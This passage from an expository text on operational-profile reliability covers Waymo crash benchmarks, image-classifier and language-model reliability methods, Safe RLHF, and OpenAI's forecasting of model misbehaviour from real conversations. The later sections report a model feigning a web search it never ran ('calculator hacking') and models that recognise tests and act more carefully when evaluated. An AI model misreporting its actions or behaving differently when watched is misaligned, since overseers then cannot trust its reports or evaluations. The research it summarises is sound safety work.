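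The human rate of 3.77 comes from the formula for $B$ with cities as cells. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of the fleet's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that people would have had. Without the Bay Area, Waymo's overall advantage would be 73% instead of 82%. Waymo's own rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so most of the difference between its 65% advantage in Los Angeles and its 90% advantage in the Bay Area comes from the benchmark.

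### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison for July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies report far more trivial contacts than human drivers do, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of 736 crash reports from all companies, 22% passed this test, counting the doubtful cases.

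Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo's rate was lower in every city except Austin, where it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

The human average weights each city by the miles people drove there. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of those miles but 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco accounts for 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. Reweighting the cities to Waymo's mix lowers the human rate to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage to 67%. The mixes are very different, but the corrections for individual cities largely cancel.

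Matching by year as well raises the human rate to 4.12 and Waymo's advantage to 69%, but it may make the estimate less accurate. Phoenix's recorded human mileage fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while its crashes stayed about the same, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

To make the two sets of human injury rates easier to compare, the table multiplies Waymo's figures by 0.68. This removes Waymo's upward adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, are not reported to the police. The two sets still cover different periods and areas, so only large differences between them mean much.

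| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Waymo's and IIHS's human benchmark rates nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. IIHS used an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County at the time, so Waymo's narrower benchmark is the better match in principle. The San Francisco gap is much larger than the 10% to 47% difference that Chen and colleagues found when they matched places within the county, so the choice of region probably affects the benchmark more than matching places within it does.

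Replacing Waymo's Bay Area benchmark with the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, would substantially reduce Waymo's overall advantage, from 82% to 71%.

IIHS judged the crashes itself, but it relied on Waymo's mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo employees. The result is still good evidence because the method is so different, but it applies only to Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison.

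Both benchmarks include older cars and drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that held for injury crashes on Waymo's streets, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.51, and Waymo's advantage would fall to 73%.

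The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. Waymo summarises a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

### Freeways, new cities and snow

Extending the operational design domain (ODD) changes the shares $q_j$ and can add cells in which the fleet has no record. Waymo has driven only limited distances on freeways and leaves freeway driving out of its comparison. Scanlon and colleagues, the same five Waymo employees who wrote *Dynamic Benchmarks*, have prepared human freeway benchmarks to use once Waymo has driven enough miles there.

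In 2023 police and mileage data for five urban areas, people had between 1.7 and 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Freeway drivers had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. A system that matched the Atlanta rate while driving on Phoenix freeways would have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as the human drivers there.

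Suppose Waymo's Phoenix fleet moved 30% of its miles to freeways and only matched the human injury rate of 0.7 there. Its overall injury rate would be 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.60. That is 69% below the old surface-street benchmark of 1.95, almost the same as the 71% in the table. The matched benchmark would be 0.7 × 1.95 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.58, and the advantage would be 62%. The old benchmark hides most of the fleet's weakness on freeways, while the matched one shows much of it and a separate freeway comparison would show all of it.

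A separate comparison for freeways requires far more miles for fatal crashes than for police-reported crashes. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a system with a quarter of the human crash rate would need 1.8 to 6.5 million freeway miles for a reliable test of police-reported crashes, but 0.7 to 1.9 billion for fatal ones. If the system's rate were 25% below the human rate, the test for fatal crashes would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles.

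Minor crashes are a poor substitute for fatal ones because the mix of crash types differs. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrians account for 9% to 21% of fatal freeway crashes, although few people walk there. A fleet could avoid most front-to-rear collisions and still respond badly to a pedestrian on a freeway.

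New cities change the mix quickly. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its comparison in June, when the comparison covered just over 220 million miles driven through the end of March. The next three months added almost a fifth of the fleet's entire record. The cars have had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

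Waymo says its current cities don't have appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. A human crash rate for snow could come from police and traffic records in a colder city, but nobody can calculate the taxis' rate in snow from their record in Phoenix.

The fleet could have a lower average crash rate than people and still be much more dangerous in some conditions. As an invented example, suppose 10% of its miles were in snow, where people have 6 injury crashes per million miles and the taxis have 30, five times as many. If rates everywhere else stayed as they are now, the taxis' overall rate would be 3.6, which is 10% below the matched human rate of 4.0.

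An ODD as the EU defines it wouldn't show what share of miles was driven in each condition, because it would include snow whether snow made up 1% of the miles or 30%. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human supervised the car. That would be enough to match a human benchmark to the cities and seasons the cars drove in, though not to the streets or hours.

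### Who bears the remaining risk

In the snow example, the fleet passes a test of average safety while putting one group of people in much greater danger. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. They accept that an automated vehicle should cause no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, and that a fair comparison needs a weighted human baseline. In Pennsylvania, for example, the fatality rate on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

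In one hypothetical case, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on net, but pedestrians face a new danger so that people in cars can be safer. A 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

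This objection also applies to a perfectly matched benchmark. Reweighting makes the comparison fair on average, but the total still combines everyone's crashes. A developer can answer the objection by reporting each group separately, as Waymo does. The table shows the main types of injury crash over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
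|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

In a secondary crash, the car has no part in the first impact but is in a later one. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. Waymo's figures show an improvement for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which is a strong reply to Goodall's example. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars rarely cause these crashes. Their rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate, and their rate of being hit from behind was 40% below it.

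Part of the benefit to car occupants comes from cars driving empty. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles that crashed had nobody inside. This can't explain the figures for pedestrians or cyclists, and it doesn't affect the airbag comparison, because airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers.

The separate figures are less certain when they rest on few crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes when human drivers would have had about 2.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's later count of nine crashes against a benchmark of 65 is far more informative, although the benchmark is the company's own. Even now, Waymo has had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

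Smaller groups may never produce enough crashes. By the bound for clean reactor tests, a group with no crashes in 271 million miles could still have a true rate as high as about 11 per billion miles (3.0 divided by that distance). If human drivers would have had fewer than three such crashes over the same miles, even a record of no crashes can't show with 95% confidence that the taxis are safer for that group.

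Koopman and Widen's list of vulnerable groups includes road workers, children, people with restricted mobility and people with darker skin. To compare the risks to these groups, researchers would need crash records that identify the group and a measure of how often its members encounter cars. A benchmark matched by place can't provide either. It might also be misleading if, for example, children walk to school at hours when the taxis are unusually busy.

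Engineers can fix a recognisable fault before anyone has measured a crash rate. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vehicle that repeatedly crashes at emergency scenes, where public pressure could force a software update before anyone knows whether human drivers do better. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash gives almost no information about the risk to children near schools, but investigators can still find out why the car hit the child.

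## Classifiers and language models whose failure rate depends on the mix of requests

A position on a map has two coordinates, so Waymo can divide a city into cells and look up how much people drive in each. An image has a coordinate for every pixel, and nobody records how often different kinds of images occur. Text is no easier to divide or count. Anyone who wants an operational profile for an image classifier or a language model has to decide what a cell is before counting the inputs in each.

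### Cells in a space of images

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the sum $\sum_k p_kc_k$ almost literally in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Their method assesses a finished classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as red and green traffic lights, and counts every wrong label as a failure.

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
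2. Estimate the probability $Op_i$ that an input in use falls into cell $i$.
3. Estimate the probability $\lambda_i$ that the classifier mislabels a random input from that cell.
4. Multiply the two and add up the results: $\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$.

Their running example has only two dimensions. The inputs are points on a square with sides of length 1, and the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. It takes 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, just under that distance, to cover the square.

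Zhao and colleagues estimate the frequencies with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. A cell close to many recorded inputs gets a high frequency even if none of them fell inside it. This step needs no labels, so a developer could use raw records from operation. They used the existing dataset instead, and point out that developers often balance such data across categories, which makes it a poor guide to the frequencies in operation.

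Zhao and colleagues estimate the failure rate in a cell by running the classifier on random points from it. If the cell contains recorded inputs, they treat the label of those inputs as correct for the random points too. If the recorded labels conflict, they count the cell as failing every time, which is suitably cautious. If the cell is empty, they use the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label. This is the weakest step, because a classifier that mislabels an entire empty cell gets a failure rate of zero there. They assume that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, but admit that this may not hold in some regions.

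The table compares the weighted result with the error on an ordinary test set and with an average that counts every cell equally. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

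On the square, most errors occur near the boundary between the two categories. That boundary runs through the middle, where inputs are common, so weighting by frequency raises the failure rate by 64%. For MNIST, it lowers the rate by almost two-thirds, apparently because the frequent cells are easier.

The published upper bound for the square, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound is correct only if the values printed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%. Neither bound accounts for mistakes in labelling the empty cells.

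### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each into only ten intervals would give $10^{784}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided the compressed space instead. They then tested only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10, which is practical.

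The estimate then leaves out the remaining cells. Counting them as certain failures, as in the bound for untested reactor demands, adds one percentage point to the failure rate if they make up 1% of use.

Even with compression, the method still has to test many versions of each image with small changes to the original pixels, because a classifier can recognise a photograph and fail on a nearly identical one. This is why its failure rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 exceed the ordinary test errors. The method assumes that all versions within a small region are equally likely, but real cameras produce some alterations, such as a change in lighting, far more often than others. The mix inside a cell can therefore be wrong, as it was in the warehouse robot's "busy" aisles.

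Dong and colleagues extended the method and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. These vehicles have limited jobs, but a general-purpose language model receives requests on any subject, so its engineers can't list a few hundred operations as Musa did for a telephone service.

### Two reading tests and one model

For language models, the usual substitute for cells is a short list of task types. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present a method called HIP-LLM that works this way. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure when the tasks are independent draws from an operational profile $\pi$. If $p_k$ is the share of task type $k$ and $\theta_k$ the probability of success on it,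 then

$$R(n,\pi)=\Big(\sum_k p_k\,\theta_k\Big)^{n}.$$

A task can consist of several related prompts, but each task has to start in a new session. If the model retains information from earlier tasks, or takes a long series of actions that depend on one another, the tasks aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

HIP-LLM estimates $\theta_k$ from test results and prior beliefs, which the assessor can state as ranges. When two task types belong to the same domain, such as two kinds of programming, results for one also inform the estimate for the other, which helps when a type has few tests. The output is a range of possible reliabilities instead of a single score.

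Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. The table shows the results of applying the formula to these scores for three mixes of the two tests.

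| BoolQ / RACE-H | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 50% / 50% | 73.1% | 4.3% | 87.0% | 25% |
| 10% / 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

GPT-4o's success rate falls by 28.5 percentage points from the first mix to the last, and Sonnet's falls by fewer than five. GPT-4o is about 50 times as likely to succeed ten times in a row under the first mix as under the last.

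Which model scores higher also depends on the mix. GPT-4o has the higher score on BoolQ, but Sonnet 4.5 overtakes it once about 3% of the tasks resemble RACE-H. The BoolQ scores are so close that their order could be due to chance, but the ranking of two models with clearly different strengths would also change with the mix.

These mixes are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often people send either kind of task. HIP-LLM's default profile takes its shares from the sizes of the test sets, which reflect the choices of the people who compiled them more than what users send. GPT-4o is also an old model, first released in 2024. Its RACE-H score looks odd, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test, and the paper's discussion of its reliability curves ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini there. A scoring error may explain this. The 55.2% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o,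 though the arithmetic would work the same way with other numbers.

### One request in several wordings

Zhao, who also worked on both of these methods, argues that a language model's reliability, like that of ordinary software, is defined for a specified group of users and a specified use. Users can differ in what they count as a failure as well as in the mix of requests they send. For example, one customer may accept a blunt answer that another would not.

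Zhao's argument applies to the mix of wordings as well as the mix of tasks, because users word the same request differently. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly. He cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That maximum doesn't show how often real users choose the worse format.

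Let $P_u(d)$ be the share of request $d$ among the users $u$, and $K_u(x\mid d)$ the probability that they express it as the text $x$. With $f(x)$ for the chance that the model fails on that text, the failure probability is

$$r_u=\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,f(x).$$

Suppose a support service fails on 1% of billing questions in formal English and 9% of those in slang. If one company's customers write formally 90% of the time and in slang otherwise, the service fails on 1.8% of their questions. If another company's customers use the two styles equally, it fails on 5%. Both companies could describe their operational profile as "100% billing questions", so reweighting by type of request would not correct for the difference.

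Treating every wording as a separate class would leave almost every class with a single request. Zhao instead suggests using users' own edits and naturally occurring alternatives to learn how wording varies. Automatic paraphrases are easier to produce, but someone still has to check that they mean the same thing as the original request and that users would write them.

Zhao proposes a claim of roughly this form for a firm that wants to deploy such a service: the firm accepts version $v$ for customers with profile $P_u$ only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include wrong billing advice, the disclosure of private account details and a false report that the problem is solved. The claim also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner.

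In his example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The firm shouldn't accept the service, even though the estimate is below the limit. If the conversations are independent and the estimate stays at 1.8%, it would take roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of them to bring the bound down to 2.5%, depending on how the bound is calculated. Several conversations about the same billing error would count for less, because they are likely to fail together.

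The claim can be checked because it is narrow. It includes the version because a new system prompt, a different filter or an updated model can change a service without its users noticing. The thresholds are hypothetical, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on a real service. The hardest part of the procedure is probably the profile, since a firm can record its customers' requests but can rarely label them all.

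### A safety budget averaged over prompts

Language-model developers have also used an expected-cost constraint in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced a version called Safe RLHF, with one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. An episode is one prompt $x$ from a training set $D$ and one answer $y$. The problem has the form of the CMDP:

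$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[C(x,y)]\le d .$$

Safe RLHF limits the average harmfulness of answers, because the ideal, that every answer to every prompt be harmless, is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. It uses a Lagrangian method, like several of the algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium.

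In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot outside a hazard has a cost of zero, but in Safe RLHF a harmless answer has a negative cost, so harmless answers can cancel out harmful ones. Suppose a harmful answer costs 4, a harmless one costs −1 and the limit is 0. If 20% of the training prompts ask for something dangerous, a model that complies with every dangerous request has a mean cost of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so it meets the limit.

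| Share of dangerous prompts | Mean cost | Mean cost if ordinary answers score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 30% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

A developer could bring this model within the limit just by adding ordinary prompts to the training set. The model could also comply with every dangerous request and still pass at 30% if it became needlessly guarded when answering ordinary questions, as in the last column.

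In 2024, Peng, Guo and colleagues called this problem "safety compensation" and proposed Rectified Policy Optimization, which constrains each prompt separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[C(x,y)]\le 0\quad\text{for every }x .$$

During training, a prompt whose mean cost is above zero counts as a violation, even if other prompts have mean costs below zero. In the experiments, the method outperformed the alternatives tested and improved safety on nearly all prompts.

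Like the robust policy for the two-option robot, a model that satisfies this constraint stays within the limit under any mix of the training prompts. The constraint does not limit the safety cost of new kinds of dangerous request that were absent from training.

The constraint still averages over the answers to a single prompt, so a model that usually refuses but occasionally complies may satisfy it. It also relies on the model that scores harm, so the same scoring mistakes affect both training and any later check that uses those scores.

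### Evaluation prompts from real conversations

A developer with enough traffic can avoid classes by drawing test prompts at random from real conversations. Each prompt then appears as often as it does in use and needs no weight. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this approach at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

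Researchers take a user's conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 12 answers in 100,000 contain a certain fault, the forecast for that fault is 12 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model to show how accurate the forecast was.

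The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

Developers usually test on difficult prompts instead, including real ones that made earlier models fail. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures per 100,000 answers on these prompts with its failures per 100,000 answers in production.

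| Kind of failure | Difficult prompts | Forecast from real conversations | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Difficult prompts are supposed to produce high failure rates, but no single factor converts the rates in the first column into the production rates in the last. Violent content was about 1,200 times as frequent on the difficult prompts as in production, while sexual content was only 61 times as frequent. As a result, violent content was more common than sexual content on the difficult prompts, even though sexual content was eight times as common as violent content in production.

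The failure rate on the difficult prompts can also move in the opposite direction from the rate in production. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for advice on violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the difficult prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in production. Over three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts from real conversations were right about the direction of change for 12 of these rates, and the difficult prompts were right for seven.

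The assumption that the new model would fail as often as the old one was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulated conversations gave a better forecast than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. The failure rate changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulated conversations gave the better forecast in eight of those. Forecasts are most useful when the rate changes substantially, but nobody knows in advance in which categories it will.

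Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their own method look worse. They say its remaining advantage over difficult prompts (p = 0.047) shouldn't count as confirmed. This openness makes the study more credible, although the study comes from the company that built the models, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations.

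### The right prompts in the wrong environment

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own production conversations and, separately, on prompts from GPT-5.2's. The model was the same in both tests, so any difference in the results came from the mix of prompts. Any difference between GPT-5.4's results on its own prompts and its real conversations came from the test environment, which didn't fully reproduce the production environment.

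The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. In the formula for the weight of a single episode, the starting situations were nearly right, but the environment's responses were not. Reweighting the prompts would not have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking.

The environment matters even more when a model edits files and runs commands, because each result affects what the model does next. In a test on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff, another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulator fooled the judge in 11.6% of cases without help, and in 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when it had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses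 and read-only network services. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better.

The mix of prompts mattered more when the conversations were older. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. WildChat is therefore a useful starting point for researchers outside the company, but a weak basis for claiming a specific failure rate.

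Even recent conversations go out of date. In many categories, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time. New tools or new groups of users could change the mix more abruptly, but the study didn't cover such a change.

### From a million conversations to a billion

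Random sampling can miss rare failures, just as ordinary driving tests can. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has a 90% chance of not including it. In a billion conversations, it would occur about 100 times.

An alternative to importance sampling is to extrapolate from test results to the larger number of queries a model receives in use, as Jones, Tong and colleagues tried in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the chance that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these chances are tiny, but the highest one rises fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. They extend this trend to forecast the highest chance among up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

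This method gives more information from a small test than counting failures does, because a query with a one-in-a-million chance of failure counts even if the model never fails on it. But the trend depends on the mix of queries in the test. If the public sends more dangerous queries than the testers did, the highest chance of failure may rise faster than forecast.

### Models that recognise a test

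Reweighting assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in the same situation in use. A reactor trip program cannot distinguish a test from real use, but a language model may be able to, because test prompts often look like tests.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from production. Many of the production conversations it labelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Most of its classifications seem to have depended on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

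A model may recognise an exam question as a test and still solve it exactly as it would for a student. The risk that recognising a test changes the model's answer is greater when the test checks for deception or cheating. In two groups of such tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. A monitor also more often judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

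In a hypothetical example, half the requests in a test are ordinary and half are risky, while in use 90% are ordinary and 10% are risky. The model is also more careful when it recognises a test.

| Requests | Share in use | Failures per 1,000 in the test | Failures per 1,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Risky | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| All, with the shares in use | | 1.4 | 6.8 |

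Reweighting gives 1.4 failures per 1,000, but the true figure is 6.8. More accurate request shares can't close the gap, because the test never measured the rate of 50 per 1,000. Even if every request were risky, the reweighted estimate would be only 5 per 1,000.

One could try to save the method by splitting each class according to whether the model recognises the test, but this may leave too little overlap between tests and production. If the model recognises 98.9% of 1,000 tests, only 11 remain to represent the 94.6% of production conversations that don't look like tests, and each would need a weight of 86. If it recognises every test, none remain to represent those conversations. The 11 would also be unusual tests, and a separate detector's verdict doesn't prove what the tested model noticed.

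Drawing tests from real traffic works better than changing the weights. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, the detector's verdicts and two measures of reasoning about being tested were all within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates. Such tests therefore reproduce the mix of requests and most of the cues that a model could respond to. They can't show how a model would behave on a request that no user has yet sent, so developers also need difficult prompts. Models recognise those prompts as tests most easily.
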